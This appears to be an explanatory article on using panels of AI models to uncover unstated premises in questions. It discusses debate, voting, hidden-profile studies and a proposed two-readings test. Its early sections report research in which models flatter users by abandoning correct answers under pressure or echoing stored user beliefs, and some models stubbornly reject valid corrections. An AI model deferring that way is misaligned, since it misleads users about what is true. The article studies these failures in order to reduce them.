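*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) compared how four small open models respond to pressure and to real evidence. When the user suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason, the models abandoned 17–74% of their correct answers, averaged over four datasets. When the user supplied a reference note that supported the right answer, the models corrected 54–64% of their mistakes. They corrected 40–56% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. This suggests that users with evidence do better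 to quote the source than to paraphrase it after "I think".

These experiments mostly use questions with one correct answer. When a question leaves out a premise, a changed answer may neither fix an error nor introduce one. Models may also be especially easy to sway on such questions. In Huang and Zhang's moral dilemmas, the effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger when a model's repeated answers differed than when they all agreed. However, a model that always interprets an incomplete question the same way would answer consistently, so not every such question would leave a model this easy to sway.

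### Two ways from 3–3 to 6–0

Suppose a user asks six models whether the train or the car is cheaper for a trip, and three answer "train" while three answer "car." In one case, the user replies to all six, "The train seems right to me." In another, the user replies, "I'm travelling alone." In both cases, all six models then answer "train."

The first reply supplied only an opinion, but the second may have supplied the missing premise. If a train ticket costs €40 per person and the car costs €70 however many people travel, the train is cheaper for one person and the car is cheaper for a family of four. The final count is 6–0 after either reply, so it doesn't show whether the reply clarified the question.

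A *two-readings test* can show more. The user opens a new conversation with each model and, without giving an opinion, asks whether the train or the car is cheaper under each reading, for one traveller and for a family of four. If the number of travellers caused the disagreement, all six models should choose the train for one and the car for four.

But the split may have had another cause. Perhaps all six models assumed one traveller, but three counted only €30 for fuel while the others added parking and wear, for a total of €70. When the user said the train seemed right, the first three deferred and switched to it. If asked again without that opinion, they would go back to recommending the car for a single traveller.

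| What caused the original split | After the user favours the train | One traveller | Family of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of travellers | 6–0 for the train | 6–0 for the train | 6–0 for the car |
| Which driving costs to count | 6–0 for the train | 3–3 | 6–0 for the car |

In the second row, the original disagreement has returned, which shows that the earlier agreement came from deference. It also shows that the number of travellers was the wrong premise, so the user should find out what each model counted as a driving cost.

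However, the test can miss deference. In the first row, three models may have switched to the train only to agree with the user, but they still pass because they never disagreed about the fares. Matching answers show that the number of travellers can explain the split, but not why each model changed its answer. The reason for the change matters less to the user, who now knows which premise to state.

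The test has other limits:

- **The user has to think of both readings.** If nobody considers parking costs, the test can show that the number of travellers isn't the explanation, but not what is.
- **Ordinary mistakes can look like a remaining disagreement.** If six models each answer correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all six are right under both readings is 0.9¹², or about 28%. One or two odd answers are therefore weak evidence of deference, while a return to the original 3–3 is much stronger.
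- **Models can share a mistake.** If all six use an outdated fare, they may agree under both readings and be wrong.
- **Values may still divide the models.** Two models can agree about the costs for each number of travellers and still recommend different ways to travel.

The new conversation matters because an opinion continues to influence the model while it remains in the text. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, that only a private grader would see their answers. The user's false claim moved the models about as much as when the user would see the reply. The researchers conclude that models treat the claim partly as information about the answer, rather than only seeking the user's approval. Asking a model to be candid is therefore not a substitute for removing the claim.

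The two-readings test is a proposal based on this reasoning, and its success rate on real panels is unknown.

### How one user can influence a whole panel

When a user sends the same opinion to every model, the models' errors can become more alike, even if they were independent before. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, so all three are wrong on about 0.1% of questions. The user then suggests the same wrong answer to all three, and each gives up a correct answer 40% of the time. Each model is now wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and all three are wrong on about 10% of such questions.

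If the user does this on half of all questions and stays silent on the rest, the correlation between two models' errors rises from 0 to about 0.16, and the panel's effective number of independent models falls from 3 to about 2.3. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the sycophancy experiments above tested models one at a time. They also leave out the tendency of models that defer to the same user to give the same wrong answer.

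Objecting only to the answers that look wrong can also produce false convergence. The user doesn't ask the models that already agree with them to reconsider, so any change is likely to reduce the disagreement. If a user challenges the panel, it is fairer to send every model the same request to check its work, without naming an answer.

The first question can influence the panel before any pushback. Sharma and colleagues found that a hint such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure" could lower accuracy by up to 27% when X was wrong. In Yao and colleagues' tests, even the statement "One of the listed options is X" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was X.

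A user can also hint at an answer by presupposing it. Someone who asks "Why is the train cheaper?" assumes that it is. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that such presuppositions swayed six models on moral judgments, preferences and debates. In a panel of models, this could prevent the disagreement that would have revealed the missing premise.

Some assistants save a user's beliefs and preferences and add them to later conversations, where these memories can influence an answer even if the question doesn't hint at them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy when the memory should have no bearing on the answer. *PersistBench* (2026) tested this with deliberately open-ended or underspecified questions, and the failures it describes include models that repeated a user's stored belief without being pressed to.

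Remembered opinions may especially affect answers to incomplete questions, because assistants can use them to fill in what the question leaves out. If several assistants remember that a user dislikes driving, they may all recommend the train even though the question doesn't mention that preference. A user who wants independent answers would do better to turn memory off, or at least use accounts that don't share a history.

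### When models resist a valid correction

A model that never changes its answer would avoid sycophancy but would also keep its mistakes. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls this failure stubbornness and measures it separately from sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues found that the models that deferred least to users also tended to use better sources less. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong, so always refusing them was a mistake. Instructions not to defer to the user also reduced trust in other sources, even though they mentioned only the user. The instructions that reduced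 deference to users most tended to reduce this trust most (correlation 0.87).

Training can have the same effect. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the share of correct answers it gave up fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of mistakes it corrected when given evidence also fell, by 54 points. Training on both pressure and evidence worked better, but the two abilities still didn't improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Training against pressure made Qwen3 8B, which already resisted pressure well, yield more on all four datasets.

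Lee added a fixed pattern to Qwen3 4B's internal activity. When the model answered without reasoning, this reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of mistakes it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Letting the model write a full reply greatly increased corrections and had much less effect on how often it abandoned correct answers.

Prompts have had mixed results. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3 4B in Lee's tests, and *SWAYed by False Premises* found that a direct instruction against sycophancy could make models more sensitive to leading questions. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with a detailed prompt that put accuracy first, which cut the average rate of yielding to pressure from 33% to 5%. None of the eight models refused to update on valid evidence, with or without the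 prompt. But the replies became colder, more often failing to acknowledge what the user had said about their feelings or situation.

That is the best evidence so far that a prompt can reduce deference without making models stubborn, but the test of stubbornness was fairly easy. In 21 of the 55 evidence scenarios the team examined with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model passed without changing its position, mostly because its first answer was already right and the new evidence didn't require a change. The type of evidence may also explain why Shapira and colleagues found a trade-off and Pulipaka and colleagues didn't. In the first study, a trusted source mostly just asserted an answer, while in the second the user supplied facts the model could evaluate, such as a colleague's written admission.

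Counts of how often models change sides can include correct updates as well as sycophancy. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong et al., 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which measures how soon and how often a model changes sides. The paper reports that larger models and reasoning models give way less. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its method to the same 55 evidence scenarios and found a change of side in 25, but in 14 of those the model had correctly updated on new evidence. Training a model to lower that count could make it worse at accepting corrections.

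A clarification differs from both pressure and evidence because users are the authority on what they meant. A user may well be wrong that the train is cheaper, but is rarely wrong about travelling alone. Few of these experiments test clarifications directly, so a model's resistance to users' opinions doesn't show how well it will accept a clarification. The two-readings test puts the premise in a new question, which avoids presenting it as an objection that a model resistant to pushback might reject.

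## What happens when models see one another's answers?

A panel can also converge without any pushback from the user if its models read one another's answers. Developers often arrange this because discussion can correct plain mistakes, but discussion can also remove the disagreement that would have pointed to a missing premise. In several experiments, groups of models settled on information that all their members already had and ignored information that only one of them had.

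### How a debate works

In a *multi-agent debate*, several models, or several copies of one model, first answer a question separately. Each then receives the others' answers and revises its own. After one or more rounds, the system usually takes a majority vote on the final answers.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested debate mainly with three copies of ChatGPT. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a vote among three copies 69%, and a debate 82%. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the four-point gap between voting and debate could be due to chance.

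One of their examples shows that a debate, unlike a vote, can produce a correct answer that neither model gave at first. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The download takes 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes in total. ChatGPT first answered 120, because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart, and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT corrected its own and reached 160.

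The team also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable". Debates usually ended in agreement, sometimes on a wrong answer that every copy gave with confidence. Prompts that made the models less likely to change their positions led to longer debates and better answers.

When the copies wrote biographies of computer scientists, they tended to leave out facts they had disagreed about. The biographies became more accurate, but a reader could no longer tell that the copies had disagreed.

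### Does the gain come from debating or voting?

A debate that ends in a vote combines discussion and voting. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two by also taking a vote on the models' first answers, before any discussion. Each test used five copies of the same small model.

| Average accuracy on seven tests | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
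| Vote among five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds in which a central agent merges the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting did best for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. For Qwen, all of voting's advantage over the shorter debate came from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six tests, both averaged about 73%. Du and colleagues had found that debate beat voting on arithmetic, but they used a different model and three copies instead of five.

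Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model of how beliefs change. Suppose a copy gives a weight of 6 to the right answer and 4 to a wrong one, so it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then sees five answers, each with the same 60% chance of being right, and adds one to the matching weight for each. On average it sees three right answers and two wrong ones, so the weights become 9 and 6, and the chance is still 60%. In a particular debate it might see five wrong answers and fall to 40%, or five right ones and rise to 73%, but these changes cancel out over many debates. In symbols,

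E[pₜ] = pₜ₋₁,

where pₜ is the chance of a correct answer after round t, and the expectation is taken given the beliefs after the previous round. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

The mathematical model assumes that copies count answers without weighing the reasons for them. A copy that could tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning would improve on average, as ChatGPT did on the download problem. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under other conditions. Theory alone can't settle whether debate helps, because that depends on which description fits real language models.

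In Choi's experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the martingale predicts. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) summarizes other research in which debate among copies of one model often failed to beat voting when both used the same amount of computing. More elaborate systems can do slightly better. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a weighted vote that drew on the debate scored 54.04% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. A simple vote among separate answers scored 52.53%, which is three fewer correct answers on a set of 198 questions.

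### Discussion between different models

Debate may work better among different models than among copies of one model, because copies can add little to each other's answers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. In the study, three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had at most ten rounds of short messages in a chat room to reach a consensus.

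One task was to estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar from a photograph. The average of a group's three separate estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the consensus after discussion by a factor of about 2.5. When the models saw each other's numbers but couldn't discuss them, their estimates improved less. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

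Mixed groups also did better than averaging when they rated 100 conference papers and forecast World Cup results. In the forecasts, the combined consensus estimates were more accurate than the average of the models' separate estimates for 31 of 44 events. However, Google's model on its own beat the mixed groups at counting disks and forecasting, and Anthropic's did at rating papers. A user who doesn't know which model is best for a task may still prefer the group, since its consensus was better than the other two models' answers.

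These results are encouraging for accuracy but less so for finding hidden assumptions. After discussing the conference papers, each model rated them again in private. On 82 of the 100 papers, these ratings exactly matched the agreed scores. The models had to judge whether a paper merited acceptance, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much originality or rigour that requires. If the models began with different standards, it would be hard to tell from their final ratings.

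Agreement can also depend on which model argues at greater length. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed 10,112 questions about cause and effect and failed to agree on only 148. DeepSeek-R1 was the less persuasive of the two, even when it was right. This may be partly because its replies in the debate were much shorter, with a median of 249 characters compared with Qwen3's 739.

### Facts that only one member knows

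Human groups also lose information in discussion. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read all the points. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones. Together the members still had every fact, so they could have worked out that A was best. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*.

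Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose candidate A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. This happened even though the researchers had warned everyone that other members might know different things. Discussion made members remember more of their chosen candidate's good points, most of which every member had already read.

Probability explains part of this. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Members also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they currently prefer, which puts a candidate with few supporters at a disadvantage.

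Later research found the same problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to make the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had three-person groups identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing the facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

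Stasser and Titus also tested whether initial disagreement would help. In 17 groups, they arranged the facts so that members would split between the two weaker candidates, expecting the conflict to bring out more information. Only 2 of these groups chose candidate A, compared with 5 of the 21 groups whose members leaned towards the same weaker candidate. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that disagreement helped. Disagreement in a panel of models may be equally unhelpful if their exchange covers only which answer is right and not why the answers differ.

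### Hidden profiles in groups of AI agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gave 65 hidden-profile tasks to groups of agents built on 15 models. In one task, the agents had to choose where to evacuate a town, and the right answer was North Hill. They all knew that a mudslide had blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which made it look like a poor choice. But one agent knew that the river was just below the bridge to West City, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. Other agents had similar clues about the tunnel to East Town.

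On average, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. More discussion didn't reliably improve accuracy. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 11% of the time after five rounds, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test on newer models. Groups of four agents discussed two options in areas such as hiring, investment and property, then voted. Across 400 runs per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups running the other models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the facts they shared favored the worse option.

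The newsletter *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) gives the same figures but attributes them to "most model families". All the models tested were Anthropic's, so the test doesn't show how a panel of models from several developers would do. Mythos 5's result suggests that better models may largely overcome the problem, though even groups of Mythos 5 agents did worse than one fully informed agent.

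A group of models can overlook an assumption that only one of them has identified, just as it can overlook a fact that only one of them has. Suppose four models discuss a safe dose of paracetamol, and only one identifies that the question doesn't specify whether the patient is an adult. The other three give the adult dose and cite each other's agreement. The fourth may never mention the patient's age, or may mention it once and then switch to the majority's answer. The group would then unanimously recommend the adult dose, which could be dangerous if the patient is a toddler.

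The comparison is inexact because an agent in a hidden-profile task can't know a fact that only another agent received, whereas all four models in the paracetamol example have the same question. Any of them could confirm that the question leaves out the patient's age once someone points this out. Premises may therefore survive discussion more often than private facts do, but these experiments didn't test that.

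### More alike without being more accurate

People's answers can converge without any discussion. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their estimates after seeing other people's. The estimates became more alike, but the group was no more accurate. People also became more confident, and the true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, according to the abstract quoted in Bownds (2011), *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"*.

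Suppose five people estimate 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120, and the true value is 110. After seeing each other's estimates, they revise them to 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The average is still 80, but someone who sees only the second set would think 110 very unlikely.

Other studies have found that social influence improves estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the findings as conflicting, with benefits in some studies and herding in others. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argues that the outcome depends on how diverse and accurate the initial estimates were. The pattern of contact may matter too. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* cites experiments in which people's estimates improved when everyone had about the same number of contacts, so no one had outsized influence.

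These studies mostly measure whether the group gets closer to the truth. Finding a hidden assumption also depends on whether unusual answers survive, and they can disappear even when the average improves. For example, nearly all of the trading-data agents copied one measure of price impact from the top-rated reports.

### What a merged answer leaves out

Some products send a question to several models and have another model combine the replies into one. This saves the user from reading several similar answers, and the combined reply can include useful points from each. But the user may not learn how many models supported a claim, or that one of them understood the question differently.

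Merging the answers to the trading-volume question could hide the question's ambiguity. A merged answer could follow the 90 agents that used dollars and report growth of 6.1% a year, or average all 150 estimates and report about 1.8%, which is wrong for both measures. It could also say that volume rose in dollars and fell in shares. Only this last answer shows the user that the question didn't specify a measure, and the merging model can write it only if the replies state what each agent measured.

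Merging answers can also discard good ideas. Azhar and Warren report that merging several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model. They don't explain in the newsletter how they identified a good idea, so the figure is only a rough indication.

Accuracy can also suffer. The central agent in Choi's experiments did poorly, though it was a small model and a stronger one would probably combine answers better. Using models from several developers doesn't necessarily help either. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites a study in which combining repeated answers from one strong model could do better than combining answers from different models.

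### When exchange helps

Discussion could make a panel better at finding hidden assumptions if it corrected ordinary mistakes but kept different readings. In the earlier invented example, a split raised the probability of a hidden premise from 20% to 39%.

Suppose discussion corrects most plain errors, so that the models still disagree on only 10% of complete questions. If they still disagree on 60% of incomplete ones, disagreement after discussion raises the probability that a question is incomplete to 60%. But if the models also adopt each other's readings, and disagree on only 15% of incomplete questions, that probability is 27%, and the panel misses most of the hidden premises. Saving the models' first answers before they see one another's protects against this.

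A model can also help the others more by explaining how it interpreted the question than by just stating an answer. If its explanation shows that it counted shares, that can help the others notice that they counted dollars. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' most successful groups, agents pointed out which facts were new to them and asked for missing ones. Li and colleagues tested several ways to encourage this on 18 of their tasks.

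| Accuracy after discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the "exchange, then decide" design, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. This design greatly improved results for both models and for a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But it changes several things at once, so it isn't clear which helped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the design did hardly any better than adding a summarizing agent.

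On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy from 23% to 47%. Accuracy came close to that of a fully informed agent only when the system put every fact into the first message.

Adding a dissenter to a group had opposite effects on two models. On a small set of tasks, one adversarial agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. A user who doesn't know how a model responds to a dissenter could easily make the discussion worse by adding one.

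The equivalent for a panel would be for each model to state its premises before it sees any other model's conclusion. The strong results for sharing facts first make this promising, but those agents had their facts in writing and only needed to repeat them, whereas a model has no written record of a premise it never noticed.

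## How can a split be turned into a stated assumption, and would one model be enough?

When a panel splits, the user still has to find the premise that the question left out and check that it explains the disagreement. The evidence on wording, pushback and discussion suggests that the models should answer separately and that the user should change one thing in the question at a time. Researchers have tested several steps of such a procedure, but apparently not the whole of it. The procedure also takes many more replies than asking one good model what the question leaves out, so it is worth using only if it finds premises that a single model would miss.

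### The procedure

1. Ask each model the question in a new conversation, in neutral words and with memory turned off.
2. Ask each model several more times, to see how much its own answers vary.
3. Group the answers by substance, ignoring differences in wording or units.
4. For each group, ask what would have to be true for that answer to be right, and note the premises that differ between groups.
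5. Pick one of these premises and write two new versions of the question, each of which settles it in a different way.
6. Put both versions to every model in new conversations.
7. Put a control version to every model too. This is the original question with an added sentence that has no bearing on the answer.

Step 4 is a key assumptions check that starts from rival answers. Steps 5 and 6 are the two-readings test from the train example, and the control is new.

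The premise can explain the split if the models agree within each new version, their shared answer differs between versions, and the split stays roughly the same under the control. If the models give the same answer to both versions, the premise doesn't affect the answer, so it wasn't a hidden assumption. If the models also agree under the control, adding a sentence may have mattered more than what the sentence said.

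### A worked example

Suppose two hospitals treat 1,000 patients each, with these results.

| Patients who survived | Mild cases | Severe cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 725 of 1,000 (72.5%) |
| Hospital B | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |

Hospital B has the higher survival rate overall, but A has the higher rate for both mild and severe cases. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because nine in ten of A's patients are severely ill, compared with one in ten of B's. If each hospital kept its two survival rates but treated equal numbers of mild and severe cases, A would save 82.5% of its patients and B 75%.

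A user gives six models this table and asks each of them five times, "Which hospital is better at keeping patients alive?" Three models nearly always choose A and the other three usually choose B. The user notices that the replies favouring A compare patients of the same severity, and writes two versions of the question to test that premise. The hospitals and the counts below are invented.

| Sentence added to the question | Answers for A | Answers for B | Models that mostly chose A |
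|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 14 | 3 of 6 |
| "Compare patients who are equally ill." | 29 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| "Compare all patients, however ill they are." | 2 | 28 | 0 of 6 |
| "Both hospitals have a car park." (control) | 15 | 15 | 3 of 6 |

Adding either premise to the question makes the models agree, but the two premises lead to opposite answers. Mentioning the car park changes almost nothing. The original question therefore left out whether to adjust for severity, and the user can now state that assumption.

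One version may still be more sensible than the other. A patient choosing between the hospitals should prefer A whether the illness is mild or severe, so the models that chose B arguably made a mistake. The overall rate suits other purposes, such as predicting how many deaths each hospital will have next year if its mix of patients stays the same. The procedure finds a premise the answer depends on, and the user has to decide which version fits the purpose.

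Another premise might also have passed the test. "Judge the hospitals by their severe cases" leads to A, and "Judge them by the total number of survivors" leads to B. With only two possible answers, different premises often lead to the same one. To tell them apart, the user can check which premise the original replies mention, or change the figures in the table so that the rival premises lead to different answers.

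### The evidence for each step

The experiments on hints and on variation within a model support using neutral wording and repeating each question. Having a model reword the question for each repeat can hide an ambiguity. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that a model has to interpret a question before it can rephrase it, so the new wording may already contain one reading. They instead made small mechanical edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym, expanding "Who's" to "Who is", or adding "Hey so" at the start.

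They then measured how much a model's answers varied across the original and edited questions. Across four datasets, this detected ambiguous questions modestly better than measures that used only the original wording, with an average AUROC of 0.62–0.64 compared with 0.53–0.59. On one of the two text datasets, it did no better than chance for two of the three models.

Grouping answers by substance is easy when each answer is the name of a hospital, but much harder when the answers are longer. In *Let Me Clarify* (2026), two coders independently grouped 592 responses by the criteria each response implied for choosing essays. They found similar numbers of groups but often disagreed about which responses belonged together. Their average adjusted Rand index was only 0.24, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. Someone with a panel of models can avoid much of this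 trouble by asking each model to end with a short, definite answer.

For step 4, it seems better to start from the rival answers than to search the question for vague words. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) studied conversations in which people appeared to agree but had understood something differently. In one method, a model picked the four most ambiguous expressions and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. In another, it wrote questions directly about how the participants had understood what was said. The direct method did better with every model, though for Gemini 3.1 Pro only by 43.0% to 39.9%. In the hospital question, a search for ambiguous words might find "better" but miss severity.

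Steps 5 and 6 have the most support. Political scientists reduced disagreement by revising a codebook, and Tang and colleagues used a similar cycle of clarifying and re-asking within single models. Discarding answers that a model didn't give again when re-asked removed many wrong answers and relatively few right ones, especially with smaller models.

In that cycle, a model that has a fact wrong may return to the same wrong answer every time, and an answer the model never produces can't enter the cycle. A second model could help with either problem by contradicting the wrong fact or producing the missing answer, but Tang and colleagues tested each model on its own. Their definition also treats two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer, so it wouldn't distinguish adjusting for severity from counting only severe cases.

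The need for this control is inferred from Rhodes's experiment, in which neutral phrases alone sometimes changed the models' labels. If a label changes after a premise is added, the premise may not have caused the change. No study described here used such a control to find a hidden assumption.

### Dropping the contested word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a similar test for arguments between people. He borrows an example from William James in which people argue about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks around a tree while the squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. He goes round the squirrel if this means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, and the argument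 ends once they separate the two meanings.

Chalmers's method of elimination tests whether a dispute is only about a word, without requiring definitions, which are often hard to give. The parties stop using the word and try to state something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute wasn't only about the word, and if they can't, it probably was. When each side has its own definition, they can replace the word with two labelled terms, one for each definition, and see whether they disagree about either.

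In the hospital example, "better₁" could mean a higher survival rate overall, and "better₂" a higher survival rate among equally ill patients. When asked again using these terms, all six models accept that B is better₁ and A is better₂. They agree about how the hospitals performed, but the original question didn't specify which comparison to make.

Chalmers adds that the same sentence can produce a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another, depending on what else each pair agrees on. The same should be true of models. Another panel could split on the hospital question because two of its models added up the columns wrongly, so a user can't assume that different panels split for the same reason.

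Dropping a word can also expose disagreement behind an apparent consensus. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines asking a group of futurists whether artificial intelligence will exist within thirty years. Many say yes, but if they have to describe what they expect to see without using the term "artificial intelligence", their predictions may conflict. When a panel of models agrees, a user could likewise ask for the answer again without the key word.

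Separating a word's meanings doesn't always settle a dispute. If a contract promises a bonus to "the better hospital", separating better₁ from better₂ clarifies the dispute, but someone with authority over the contract still has to choose which meaning determines who gets the money.

### When the models still disagree

If the models still split 3–3 after the user tells them to compare equally ill patients, the user may have picked the wrong premise, or the question may be missing several. The market-efficiency question lacked at least two, and each seemed unimportant until the other was fixed. The other candidates from step 4 are therefore worth trying, first one at a time and then together. The working in the replies may also reveal a plain mistake, such as a misread column.

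The split could also come from a factual dispute, because the two hospitals may not mean the same thing by "severe". Suppose that 300 of the patients Hospital A called severe would have counted as mild at Hospital B, and that 294 of them survived. By B's standard, A's survival rates would be 97% for mild cases (389 of 400) and 56% for severe ones (336 of 600). A would still have the higher rate for mild cases, but B would now have the higher rate for severe cases, at 60%. Models that use the table's labels as given could then disagree with models that allow for a difference in standards.

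Adding "Both hospitals define severe in the same way" should make these models agree, which would show that their disagreement depends on that assumption. But the assumption may be false. Users can choose which comparison to ask for, but not how the hospitals classified their patients, so they should check the hospitals' records before relying on the new answer.

The models may also agree on every fact but weigh values differently. Some might give extra funding to the hospital that treats more severely ill patients, and others to the one where the money would save the most lives. If the user adds "The aim is to save as many lives as possible" and the models then agree, that priority was the missing premise. If the user wanted advice on which priority to adopt, no clarification can settle the matter, and the best reply explains what follows from each priority.

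Chalmers's test is less reliable for such questions. In a language whose only moral word was "good", people who stopped using it would have no way to state their moral disagreements, but the disagreements would still be real. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion and thinks it is rare in English, arising only for words that express especially basic concepts. "Ought" may be one of them. A disagreement about what someone ought to do may therefore be about more than words, even if it seems impossible to restate without "ought".

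### Asking one model instead

The simplest alternative to a panel is to ask one model, "What does this question leave unstated that could change the answer?" The user has to ask because models seldom raise the matter themselves. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) found that GPT-3 models could recognize "When did he land on the moon?" as ambiguous when the prompt included labelled examples, but rarely asked who "he" was. Telling them to ask for clarification when necessary made little difference.

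Su and Cardie found this gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it in most of the ten models they tested, not only in GPT-4o. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

Recognizing that something is missing is easier than naming it. Su and Cardie also compared the kinds of ambiguity that models and people identified. Almost all the models attributed ambiguity too often to names shared by several people or things, and too rarely to scope. The question "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A list from one model may therefore overrepresent some kinds of premise and underrepresent others.

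Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, had six open models look for ambiguities in the instructions for a particle physics analysis. Each model made ten attempts and could report up to three ambiguities each time. Of the 172 reports, Hammad and Nojiri judged 38 useful, 79 partly useful and 55 off-target. One useful report concerned a rule that an event must contain exactly one lepton (here, an electron or a muon), which didn't specify whether to count electrons and muons together or separately.

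The largest two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, produced 30 of the 38 useful reports. The other four produced eight, so for this task one strong model was more useful than several weak ones. The useful reports were also repetitive, with 27 of them concerning just two issues. The classification is somewhat subjective, because ChatGPT helped with it and the researchers reviewed the results. All six models are also now old.

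Simply asking for a list may work better with newer models. Tang and colleagues asked models to list every plausible answer to an ambiguous question, and compared the results with those from their full cycle of clarifying and re-asking. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which are highest when a list is both accurate and complete.

| 1,000 ambiguous questions | One request for a list | Full cycle |
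|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.9 | 49.3 |

GPT-5.5 got nearly all the benefit from a single request. A list of answers gives the user the rival answers that a panel would otherwise supply, though it doesn't yet state the premises behind them.

### Measuring which premise matters

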